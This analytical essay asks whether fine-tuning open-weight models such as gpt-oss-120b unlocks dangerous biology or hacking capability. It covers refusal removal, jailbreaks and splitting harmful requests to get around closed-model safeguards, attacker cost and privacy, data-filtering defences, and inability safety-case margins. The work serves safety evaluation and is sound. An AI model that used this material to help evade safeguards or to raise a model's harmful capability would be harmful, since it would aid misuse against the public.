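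The zeros on the cyber ranges are weak evidence of no improvement, because a test that no model passes can hide gains, just as a saturated one can. A model that used to fail at step one of five and now fails at step four still scores zero. The zeros do show that neither version could complete these attacks unaided under OpenAI's test conditions, which is the information needed for the safety decision.

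### Why others may get further

Apart from measurement error, the score from one fine-tuning method is a lower bound on the best score that any method could reach within a given budget. If one method scores 58, another might still reach 65. OpenAI accepts this in the model card, which describes the cybersecurity results as likely lower bounds.

The bound is safer to apply to the fine-tuned score than to the gap, because a poor prompt for the original model can inflate the gap, as it may have done in Bridgewater's case. The fine-tuned score can also be too high by chance or because training questions resemble the test. These are reasons to check the measurement, but they don't remove the asymmetry between finding a method that works and ruling out all the others. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests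 can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

OpenAI's training data and tool set-ups give reason to think it fell short of the maximum. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and covering only some of the relevant skills. Their tool set-ups were simple, and they cite work in which more elaborate ones, with several copies of a model sharing a task, improved performance.

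The number of attempts matters too. The researchers estimated from the shape of their results that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. If attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, 28 would be enough. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, so additional attempts help less, and the researchers' formula allows for that. They think hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-funded group working on its own machines, but might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

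They also did no further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining text and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. Further pretraining on such text might add knowledge that reinforcement learning cannot. To look for signs of this, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well in biology, which suggests that adding the text back wouldn't bring quick gains. But these are different models, so the comparison is weak evidence, and the researchers still list the lack of further pretraining as a limitation because it might help.

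Other experiments leave the matter open. *The Open-Weight Problem* describes a team that trained small language models on text without material on biological risks. After later fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, the models still performed well below one that had seen it from the start. This is encouraging for developers who filter training data, but it compares two different models, so it doesn't measure how much the fine-tuning added. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* compares a fine-tuned model with its own base, using Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose pretraining left out certain viruses. Fine-tuning on the kind of data that had been left out improved its predictions of unfamiliar viral sequences. The gain can't come from removing refusals, because a model that only predicts sequences doesn't refuse requests.

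Methods for training models and connecting them to tools will improve, and people will be able to use the improved methods on weights they downloaded in 2025. OpenAI's result is probably a high estimate of what an ordinary attacker could have done that year, but it is a much less reliable guide to what a capable attacker could do with the same weights three years later.

Once a model complies with nearly every request, removing its remaining refusals can't add much. OpenAI's measurement of the gain from removing refusals is therefore close to complete, and the uncertainty is about the gains from tools and skill.

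### The comparison with o3 and with rival open models

The paper also compares the fine-tuned model with models from other lines of development. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on Tacit Knowledge and lower than o3 on the other three internal tests, though the model card shows o3 ahead on all four. It scored three points lower than o3 on the professional hacking challenges. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3.

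None of these results measures what fine-tuning added. OpenAI used o3 as a stand-in for the threshold because it had already judged o3 to be below High. A model that does no better than o3 on the relevant tests is presumably also below High.

The comparison with open-weight models was meant to assess marginal risk, or whether the release would give people much that they could not already download. It was uneven by design, because OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking. This probably makes the other models look weaker than they would be if an attacker fine-tuned them.

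Among open-weight models, OpenAI at first compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model generally did better. During the project, other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. In follow-up tests, OpenAI found these models competitive with its fine-tuned model and concluded that gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

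### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) reports that it made 17 of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. One recommendation was to report refusals separately from failures of ability, and OpenAI responded with results for the version trained only to stop refusing. Without those results, readers could not tell how much of the gain came from the model's greater willingness to answer. Another recommendation led OpenAI to add the training data on faulty laboratory procedures. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

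In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" in which it also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

This weakens the argument from o3. METR notes that o3 had already passed the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. A model slightly below o3 could therefore be quite close to High. The 12-point shortfall on ProtocolQA is somewhat reassuring, but outsiders can't tell how much weight OpenAI gives to that test.

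OpenAI rejected a recommendation to give the model several tries on every test and keep the best result, saying it had already done some of this and expected little further gain. Its published results are consistent with this, though the decision leaves the lower bound a little looser than necessary.

METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request. It could only recommend steps that would take at most 14 working days, and it did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the new weights, so that an attacker could start with much of the expensive work already done.

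### Newer open-weight models

Tests of newer models since then have mostly been narrower. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and NVIDIA, which hosts it, has a table comparing its scores on six biology and chemistry tests with those of three other models. Kimi K3 is ahead on all six. On a virology test, for example, it scores 48.0% and Muse Glimmer scores 37.0%. The table has no scores for a fine-tuned version of Muse Glimmer.

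The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point included two altered models without safeguards in a 2026 test of 27 systems on questions about terrorism, and compared them with their standard counterparts. The comparison mainly measures willingness to answer. Each model got one try at each prompt, with no follow-up, and the researchers call all their figures lower bounds.

The closest thing to a repeat of OpenAI's cybersecurity experiment had a very different result. A team of seven fine-tuned three newer open-weight Qwen models. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports average gains of 23.76% on CyberGym, the vulnerability benchmark that Google also uses, and 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. These may be percentage points or proportional increases. The team's best model reached 63.24% on CyberGym.

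If the figures are right, a small team can still add a good deal of cybersecurity skill to a recent open-weight model, and the flat result for gpt-oss-120b doesn't hold for open models in general. The training, base models and tests all differed from OpenAI's, so it's unclear which of these differences mattered. Li and colleagues, most of whom appear to be writing under pseudonyms, measured the gains themselves, so the size of the effect needs an independent check.

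## Whether fine-tuning adds less to stronger base models

The experiments behind OpenAI's flat cybersecurity result and the gains reported for newer Qwen models differ too much to show whether fine-tuning adds less to stronger base models.

Studies that address this question more directly have mixed results. On a fixed test, the gain from fine-tuning often shrinks as base models improve. It shrinks much less on unfamiliar tasks, and in some experiments the stronger base model gains more. None of these studies has all the controls needed for a convincing test.

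### What a convincing test needs

Testing whether fine-tuning adds less to stronger base models requires scores before and after fine-tuning for models of different generations but similar size. Newer models are often larger, and either difference could produce a trend. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned fourteen models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In two of their four model families, the larger model was also newer and could process more of each experiment, so they drew their main conclusions from the other two.

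Every base model should get the same training data and method. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a platform that does this, training Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B on public datasets with standardised settings. Fixed settings are fair for ranking datasets, which is the platform's purpose, but they may not be fair for comparing base models, because settings that suit one model can ruin another.

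In an extreme example from *GAIN* (2026), training all of a model's weights on about 200,000 tokens cut the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, by 24% on text from the field. The same training raised the perplexity of the much stronger Mistral-7B by 62%. These two results alone don't show that fine-tuning harms strong models. The paper's explanation is that 200,000 tokens is far too little data for training every weight of Mistral-7B.

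Each base model therefore needs an equally thorough search for good training settings, and the best settings may differ between models. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass through 51,200 examples, with the same number of training updates. Researchers who chose good settings for an old model and bad ones for a new model could accidentally make fine-tuning appear to add 22 points less to the new one.

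A base model's score before fine-tuning can be low partly because the model doesn't follow the answer format. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a model with 0.6 billion parameters from 22.2% to 60.5% at sorting bank customers' questions, and that it taught models of this size to follow the basic answer format. A model with 4 billion parameters already did well without fine-tuning and gained less on broad tests. Stronger base models need less help with format, so they can have less room to improve even if fine-tuning teaches every model the same amount about the subject. Giving each base model a good prompt with solved examples removes much of this effect.

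All the base models must also answer the same questions. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, grouped factual questions by how well each model already knew the answers, then averaged the groups' scores. After training on 1,920 partly known facts, Llama 3 8B averaged 57.5% and the larger Llama 3 70B averaged 54.9%. Each group contained different questions for each model, so the lower average doesn't mean that the larger model knew less. The grouping suited a study of how training affects knowledge, but it makes these averages unsuitable for comparing the models' room for improvement.

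Scores on the test have to be well below the maximum, and its questions should be missing from the pretraining data. Suppose two base models can really solve half the problems, and fine-tuning raises both to 70%. If the newer base has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it scores 60% before fine-tuning and 76% afterwards. Its measured gain is 16 points instead of 20, although fine-tuning improved both models' real ability by the same amount.

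Chance can also produce a downward trend. If bad luck makes a base score 3 points too low, its headroom will be 3 points too high, so a graph of headroom against base scores tends to slope downwards even when there is no real trend. Testing each base twice fixes this, with one score used to rank the bases and the other to calculate the gain. Comparisons across tasks have the same problem. In *More with Less*, the satellite-image model gained less in areas where it started higher, with a rank correlation of −0.71, but this figure comes from only a few areas and is not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.088).

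### Two studies of school mathematics

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, found that better models gain less from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned seven of Meta's Llama and Llama 2 models on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The scores before fine-tuning come from Meta, which gave each model eight solved examples in the prompt.

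| Base model | Before | After | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 11.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 41.6 | 27.0 | 32% |
| Llama 13B | 17.8 | 43.0 | 25.2 | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 50.0 | 21.3 | 30% |
| Llama 33B | 35.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 | 30% |
| Llama 65B | 50.9 | 59.3 | 8.4 | 17% |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.8 | 63.2 | 6.4 | 15% |

The gain from fine-tuning falls from about 25 points to about 6 as the base models get stronger. The test's ceiling doesn't explain this, because the best of these models scored 63% after fine-tuning and GPT-4 had already scored 92%. Among the five smaller models, the gain shrinks in points but not as a share of errors, since fine-tuning removed about 30% of each model's errors. For the two largest, the gain is smaller by any of the usual measures.

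Those two may have been trained less well. Yuan and colleagues used the same learning rate and three passes through the full dataset for every size. When they trained on an eighth of the data, Llama 2 70B scored 57.8% after 3 passes and 38.9% after 24, while Llama 7B scored 16.5% and 17.9%. Large models were evidently much more sensitive to the number of passes, and three may not have been the best choice for them on the full dataset.

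The stronger model still gained less when both had more training data. Yuan and colleagues had several of their fine-tuned models write extra solutions to the training problems and kept the correct ones, about 110,000 examples. With these, Llama 7B reached 49.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 64.8%, for total gains of 38 and 8 points.

Most of this trend appears between model sizes rather than between generations. Moving from Llama to Llama 2 raised the gain from fine-tuning by 2 points at 7B, but lowered it by 4 at 13B and by 2 between the 65B and 70B models. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

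Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, reached the opposite conclusion about additional data. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on GSM8K and on multi-step factual questions, coding and instruction following. They then fitted a curve to each model's scores:

score = a × D^(1/b)

D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants for each model and task. Doubling D multiplies the score by 2^(1/b). The researchers concluded that larger and better base models improve even more as the data grows.

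When Llama 3 is fine-tuned on more GSM8K examples, the stronger model's score rises by a smaller percentage but by more points. The fitted b is 7.28 for the 8B model and 9.07 for the 70B model, so each doubling of the examples raises the 8B model's score by 10.0% and the 70B model's by 7.9%. The 70B model's percentage applies to a higher score, so going from 3,750 examples to 7,500 adds 6.3 points to it, compared with 5.6 for the 8B model.

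But changing the scale can't reconcile the two studies. Both teams fine-tuned the same three Llama 2 models on GSM8K. The next table shows each model's score with the full training set and how many of those points came from the last doubling of the data. The figures for Raghavendra and colleagues come from their fitted curves.

| Llama 2 model | Yuan: score | Yuan: last doubling | Raghavendra: score | Raghavendra: last doubling |
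|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 41.6 | 7.0 | 21 | 2.3 |
| 13B | 50.0 | 4.7 | 36 | 3.3 |
| 70B | 63.2 | 2.2 | 82 | 7.8 |

The gains run in opposite directions on the same task with the same base models. The scores also differ by about 20 points at 7B and 70B. The 82% may be an extrapolation, because Raghavendra and colleagues did fewer training runs with their 70B models, but that can't explain the gap at 7B.

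The explanation probably lies in how the teams trained and tested their models. Raghavendra and colleagues used a lower learning rate, solutions that spell out each sub-question, and smaller batches for the smaller models. They also tested with a penalty on repeated words and numbers. Solving an arithmetic problem usually means repeating numbers, so the penalty could have lowered scores, perhaps more for weaker models. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered.

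Yuan and colleagues' results are more useful for judging how much room a model has to improve, because they include each base model's score before training. The fitted curve can't supply that score because it always gives zero for zero examples. The curve would also pass 100% for Llama 3 70B at about 30,000 examples, so that model's gains would have to slow not far beyond the 7,500 used.

Raghavendra and colleagues checked for memorised test questions, which Yuan and colleagues did not report doing. They tested their fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models on GSM1k, a separate benchmark meant to catch models that had already seen GSM8K's test questions, and found a similar rise with more data. Memorisation therefore probably didn't cause the rise for that model. The check covered only one base, so it can't show whether memorisation contributed to the difference between bases.

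### Newer comparisons

The clearest recent evidence of shrinking gains comes from the psychology models. Oh and Gobet scored each model by the probability it gave to the choices people made. They report the average negative logarithm of that probability, in nats, so lower is better. Fine-tuning lowered the score by 0.203 nats for Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.138 for Qwen3-14B. For Llama 3, the gain fell from 0.295 at 1B to 0.158 at 8B.

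These figures are for new participants in experiments that were in the training data. Human choices are partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them. After fine-tuning, the models all scored close together, so they may have been near that limit. Oh and Gobet also tested the models on eighteen experiments that were not in the training data. The table shows the lead of a model ten times larger, before and after fine-tuning.

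| Models and test | Lead before (nats) | Lead after (nats) | Fall in the fine-tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, familiar experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3, familiar experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.151 |
| Llama 3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.032 |

The last column is the first lead minus the second, or how much less the larger model gained from fine-tuning. The gain shrank three to five times faster on familiar experiments than on new ones. Much of the shrinkage on familiar experiments was therefore probably due to the models reaching the limit of what anyone could predict, rather than to large models learning less.

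*Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (Zhao, Yang and Jiang, 2026) reports training Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in fitness coaching using the same three stages. On two professional exams, the smaller model's scores rose by 10.1% and 12.7%, and the larger model's by 9.3% and 7.0%. These percentages are relative to each model's starting score, so the same gain in points looks smaller for a model that started higher. On the second exam, the larger model did gain fewer points, because the smaller model gained 8.9 and a 7.0% rise on a 100-point scale can't exceed 7. On the first exam, the smaller model gained 5.2 points from a start of 51.6, and the larger model gained more than that if it started above 56.

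*S0 Tuning* (2026) reports much larger gains on larger models. The method adjusts only the starting state of a recurrent model's internal memory. It added 2.6 points to a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 44.0 points, from 32.1% to 76.1%, to one with 9 billion. The paper suggests that larger models have more hidden capability to unlock. That is plausible, because a method that changes so little can probably bring out a skill more easily than it can teach one. A heavier form of fine-tuning might help the small model much more than this method did.

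Comparisons across generations are harder to find. *No Second Run* (2026) covers several generations, including Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and fine-tunes every base on the same 6.33 billion tokens. The paper's own model ranked second to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both before fine-tuning and after it, when their average scores were 81.3 and 83.8. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that better bases stayed ahead throughout training. A stable ranking helps in choosing a base model, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning adds less to stronger ones, because the leader's lead can shrink or grow without changing the ranking.

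### Why gains might shrink or grow

The main explanation for shrinking gains is that newer models have already learned more of what fine-tuning would teach them. Yuan and colleagues explain their results this way, and Jeong and colleagues suggested something similar for medical models that had probably been pretrained on the same research articles. OpenAI explains the flat cybersecurity result similarly, but by post-training, because it had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively on general computer work.

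This argument applies best to public material, because a new base model has no such head start on private records or on a task that nobody has trained for. Fine-tuning gains on those should shrink less, as they did on the psychology experiments the models hadn't seen.

The main argument that fine-tuning adds more to stronger models is that they learn more from each example. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models improved more in reinforcement learning on mathematics for the same data and the same computing power. The advantage levelled off as the models grew, so it may not add much at the largest sizes.

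Stronger base models have another advantage in reinforcement learning on long tasks. Training compares a model's better attempts with its worse ones, so the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt earns the same reward. The method Zhao and colleagues used made 16 attempts at each problem and skipped any on which all 16 earned the same reward.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A base model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the task in only 0.08% of attempts, so about 99% of tasks produce no success in 16 attempts and give it nothing to learn from. At 90% per step, it completes 12% of attempts, and 87% of tasks produce at least one success to learn from. At 99.9% per step, all 16 attempts succeed on 73% of tasks, so it has little left to learn.

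On the same tasks, reinforcement learning could therefore add very little to a weak base model, a lot to a stronger one and little again to a very strong one. A study would then find that gains grow or shrink with the strength of the base model, depending on whether it tested only the weaker or only the stronger half of that range. On longer tasks, the same rise and fall occurs at stronger base models.

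Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skill or only makes its existing skill more reliable. Sceptics point out that a base model can sometimes match its trained version if it gets enough attempts, much as the base of Strozzi's text-editing model did. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also supports them. Fine-tuned reasoning models led their base by 27% on average, but the lead mostly disappeared after reinforcement learning aligned the base with the test task. Gains from distillation, which is training on a stronger model's answers, did persist. Other researchers argue that longer and more varied training can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, however many attempts it had. Both sides could be right about different training runs. The 2026 result also doesn't show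 that training is useless, because the base needed training to catch up. If a user can't check the answers, moving from one success in fifty attempts to forty in fifty is a large gain in capability, whether or not the skill is new.

### How pretraining changes the gain

Two bases with about the same general ability can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, depending on what their developers left out of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this with medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained small models from scratch in four main steps:

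1. A program ranked web documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the most medical ones, up to 20% of the text.
2. They pretrained a model on the rest.
3. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, changing the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They call this suppression.
4. They fine-tuned the finished model on medical research articles from PubMed, and counted the tokens it needed to predict such articles as well as a model pretrained on everything.

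For comparison, they pretrained some models on the filtered text without suppression. To some of those, they then applied "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Each attack used the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against that model, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the results. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens needed to catch up.

| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering and suppression |
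|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, models with suppression needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as those without it, though both were almost equally good at predicting general text. A developer who knew only their general scores could not have predicted this difference.

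The table also shows why a claim about headroom should state the number of training tokens. A suppressed model starts further behind in medicine than a filtered one, so it has more to gain, but it gains more slowly. With 0.1 million tokens, the filtered model with about a billion parameters catches up, but the suppressed one doesn't. With 2.1 million, both have caught up, and the suppressed model has improved more.

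None of these defences withstood much fine-tuning. The 2.09 million tokens come to roughly 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the pretraining data. Filtering alone, which people often recommend for open-weight models, failed after a twentieth as many tokens. Overcoming it took slightly less fine-tuning in larger models than in smaller ones.

That looks much weaker than the filtering experiment on biological risks, in which 300 million tokens of fine-tuning did not close the gap. The two experiments may have used different standards for catching up. Predicting medical articles depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, while answering medical questions requires facts. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model was still behind the filtered one after about eight times the fine-tuning it had needed to catch up on PubMed text. They pretrained only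 one model for each setting, with at most about a billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether suppression would slow an attacker as much on a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.

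## What this means for arguments that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous

Two models with almost the same general ability can respond very differently to the same fine-tuning, as the models with suppressed medical knowledge did. So a developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous has to fine-tune that model, measure the result, and allow for the chance that other people will fine-tune it better.

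### The premises of an inability argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The tests track the harm, so a model that fails them could not give the dangerous help.
2. The testers brought out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could have at the time.
3. The highest score they obtained is below the capability threshold.
4. Nothing that people are likely to do to the model after its release will close the gap.

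Before release, testers need to fine-tune a model to bring out its full ability. A claim that the model will remain too weak to be dangerous after release also has to cover fine-tuning by everyone else, with data and methods that may not exist yet.

An argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous only needs poor test results to show that the model can't cause the harm. Good results don't have to show that it can, so the tests can be easier than a real attack. Wallace and colleagues write that a good result on their hacking tests would not guarantee that a model had reached OpenAI's High level, but that a poor one strongly indicates that it lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself.

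In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues also require testers to be about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways to cause harm with the model. They expect developers to find this hard to show because no team will think of everything. Attackers may, for example, build better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. *Safety Cases* suggests that the developer either argue that such improvements will be small, or track them and reassess the model as they appear.

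Reassessment works for a closed model because the developer can add safeguards or switch the model off. After an open-weight release, the developer can still run new tests but can't act on a bad result. Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for a limited period, the deployment window, and compare extending it to renewing a certificate in other industries. Downloaded weights don't expire, so the claim about later changes has to hold for as long as anyone might want to use them.

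The kind of fine-tuning also matters. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning the "gold standard" for inability arguments. If a model still can't do a task after training on demonstrations of it, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task the way the demonstrations show. They consider failure after reinforcement learning weaker evidence, perhaps because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from.

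OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning when it tested gpt-oss-120b. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, but this did not improve the scores. They report no equivalent test in biology, so by the standard in *Safety Cases*, OpenAI's evidence of inability is more complete for cybersecurity.

### Why an overtaken specialist doesn't help

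The claim about changes after release concerns the best version of the evaluated model that anyone is likely to make. A specialist that a newer general model has beaten was fine-tuned from a different model or, like BloombergGPT, trained from scratch. Neither its score nor the general model's score rules out any result from fine-tuning the evaluated model.

The model being evaluated may itself be the newer general model that beat the older specialist. If so, the developer still has to find out whether fine-tuning would raise its score above the threshold for dangerous capability.

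Past before-and-after tests are better evidence. If fine-tuning had added between 2 and 5 points to each of a dozen similar models on a similar task, we could reasonably expect a similar gain for the next one. The results so far vary too much to support such a prediction. Medical training often made models worse, while Bridgewater's training on document sorting seems to have helped a great deal. A developer can use such results to decide which capabilities to examine most closely, but they don't replace fine-tuning the model in question.

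The mistaken inference is easy to make when applying commercial comparisons to safety, but neither Mollick nor Wallace and colleagues nor Clymer and colleagues make it.

### Adding a margin

A sound inability argument compares the threshold with the fine-tuned score plus a margin:

tested fine-tuned score + justified margin < capability threshold

The margin has to cover chance error in the test, better methods the testers could have used but didn't, and improvements that come later. Chance error can push a score up or down, but the other two always mean the model is more capable than the test indicated.

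In the earlier example of a 100-question test about growing viruses, the threshold was 60. If the released model scores 35 and the developer's fine-tuned version scores 45, the fine-tuned version is 15 points below the threshold. The standard error on a test of that length is about 5 points, so the developer would have to add about 8 points to the 45 to get a limit that they could be 95% confident the true score doesn't exceed. That removes more than half of the 15-point margin, before any allowance for an attacker who does better than the developer.

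Suppose the developer also finds that each doubling of the training data adds 3 points, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker with four times as much data would gain another 6 points, for a total of 59. With eight times as much data, the total would be 62 and the argument would fail. A 400-question test would need an allowance of only about 4 points for chance, so the total with eight times the data would be 58 and the argument would hold.

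Later improvements in fine-tuning are the hardest part to estimate. One could fine-tune an old open-weight model with current methods and compare its score with the fine-tuned score its developer published at release. The difference would show how much the newer methods had added to the same weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would suit this well, because the company published results from a serious attempt to fine-tune it in 2025.

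If the gap is very large, a rough estimate may be enough, as OpenAI decided for gpt-oss-120b and AI research. This saves effort and is reasonable if the developer has good grounds for thinking that the gap is larger than any plausible gain from fine-tuning. It is unreasonable if the model is a few points short and the developer assumes that fine-tuning adds little.

### The case that fine-tuned older models add little risk

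A better argument for worrying less about fine-tuning is that people who want a capability will use the best tool they can get. If a new general model scores 80 on the virus questions, nobody needs to collect training data and rent chips to raise an older model to 65. Fine-tuning takes skill and time, and anyone patient enough to do it well could instead wait for the next general model. Developers also have limited time and money for safety, and might do more good by working on the newest models.

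Much of this argument is right. It explains why an old model can stop mattering even though fine-tuning would still improve it a great deal, and it shows how overtaken specialists can properly serve as evidence. But an inability argument is about absolute capability, and this one is about marginal risk. A release can add little risk even if the model is capable of causing harm.

An estimate of marginal capability compares the best version of the new model with the best alternative that the same person could use, so it depends heavily on which alternative is chosen. The next table uses invented scores for a case where a developer is about to publish weights that somebody could fine-tune to a score of 65.

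| Alternative | Score | What the release appears to add |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed general model, ignoring its safeguards | 80 | Nothing |
| Best rival open-weight model, as released | 50 | 15 points |
| The same rival after similar fine-tuning | 58 | 7 points |

The release adds nothing for a person who can get full use of the closed model. For someone who can't get past that model's safeguards, the release adds 7 points over the best alternative, the fine-tuned rival. The 15-point figure overstates what the release adds because it comes from comparing a fine-tuned model with one that nobody has fine-tuned.

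Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the gpt-oss comparison had this last problem. They partly corrected for it by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently based on DeepSeek R1 with web browsing added. They also point out that the unequal treatment mostly favoured their own model, so a rival that still beat it was probably more capable. The comparison is therefore better at confirming that a release adds little than at showing how much it adds when the new model comes out ahead.

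### What an attacker can actually use

The highest-scoring general model is often closed, and its developer can make it harder to misuse in several ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists protections against using its models for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers (separate programs that look for dangerous exchanges), exemptions for trusted users only, and continual searches for new ways around the safeguards. Some models also refuse almost everything in the relevant field, as Claude Fable 5 did with hacking challenges.

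Attackers may get past these protections with a jailbreak, which is a request worded to evade them, or by splitting a harmful job into questions that each look harmless. To allow for this, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with a version of o3 that did not refuse, which they describe as an upper limit on what an attacker could get out of the closed model.

Comparing the fine-tuned open model with a version of o3 without refusals makes the marginal risk of an open-weight release look as small as possible. If the open model scores lower, it adds nothing for an attacker who can defeat o3's safeguards completely. But an attacker who gets useful answers from o3 only occasionally could still do much better with the open model. The better the closed model's safeguards work, therefore, the more useful an open alternative is to an attacker.

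The same release also weakens the argument that attackers will simply use the newest general model. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. A more capable general model was therefore already available to the public, behind safeguards. If that had been enough to make an open-weight release harmless, OpenAI would not have needed to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b.

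Which kind of model is cheaper depends partly on how much the attacker uses it. For a few questions, a subscription to a closed model is cheaper than fine-tuning and needs no expertise. For a job that takes hundreds of attempts, a smaller model on the attacker's own machines may be cheaper, and no provider can cut off access. Fine-tuning can be very cheap, as it was in *FinLoRA*, although OpenAI assumed a far larger budget for a serious attempt to fine-tune a model for biology or hacking.

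Attackers also care about privacy. The developer of a closed model may keep, examine and report the requests it receives, while a person running downloaded weights sends nothing to anyone. Wallace and colleagues give comparisons with existing technology more weight when a model is open-weight, because its developer can't meaningfully intervene after release. This also makes an open-weight model more attractive than an equally capable closed one to people who want to hide what they are doing.

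Finally, people may be able to fine-tune the newer generalist too. If it has open weights, the older model matters less, but only because the same risk now applies to a stronger base model. A developer who cites the newer model as a reason not to worry about an older one should expect someone to ask how the newer one scores after fine-tuning.

### How long a specialist stays ahead

Overtaken specialists can help us measure marginal risk as a length of time. Suppose the best open-weight generalists improve by g points a month on some test, and fine-tuning the newest one adds H points. If someone fine-tunes it soon after its release, later generalists will catch up with the specialist in H/g months. For example, if fine-tuning adds 12 points and generalists improve by 3 points a month, they will catch up in four months.

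Those four months are also how long an attacker who didn't fine-tune would have had to wait for an equally capable open model. If generalists overtake specialists within weeks, fine-tuning brings a capability forward by only weeks. This is the best point about risk to draw from overtaken specialists, and it supports the view that fine-tuning an old model often matters less than the arrival of the next one.

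A newer general model's win over an older specialist is relevant to these arguments only under three conditions. First, attackers must be able to use the newer model freely, which excludes the most famous example, GPT-4, because it is closed. Second, the specialist must be about as good as anyone could have made it, because a newer model will soon overtake a poor specialist even if a better one would have kept its lead for years. Third, the comparison must involve the dangerous task, because a short-lived lead at sorting financial headlines gives little indication of how long a lead in virology would last.

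Even where all three conditions hold, a newer general model quickly overtaking a specialist is not reassuring about absolute risk, because it means the dangerous capability will soon be available without any fine-tuning.

The same arithmetic applies to the gap between open and closed models. If open-weight models trail closed ones by L months, then a closed generalist that crosses a capability threshold gives the world L months' warning before an unmodified open model does the same. Fine-tuning shortens the warning:

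warning before a fine-tuned open model crosses the threshold = L − H/g

With a lag of six months and the figures above, the warning falls from six months to two. With a lag of three months, a fine-tuned open model would cross the threshold a month before the best closed generalist, so the best generalist would not always be the attacker's best tool. The formula assumes steady progress and the same gain from fine-tuning each time, so real warning times would be less regular.

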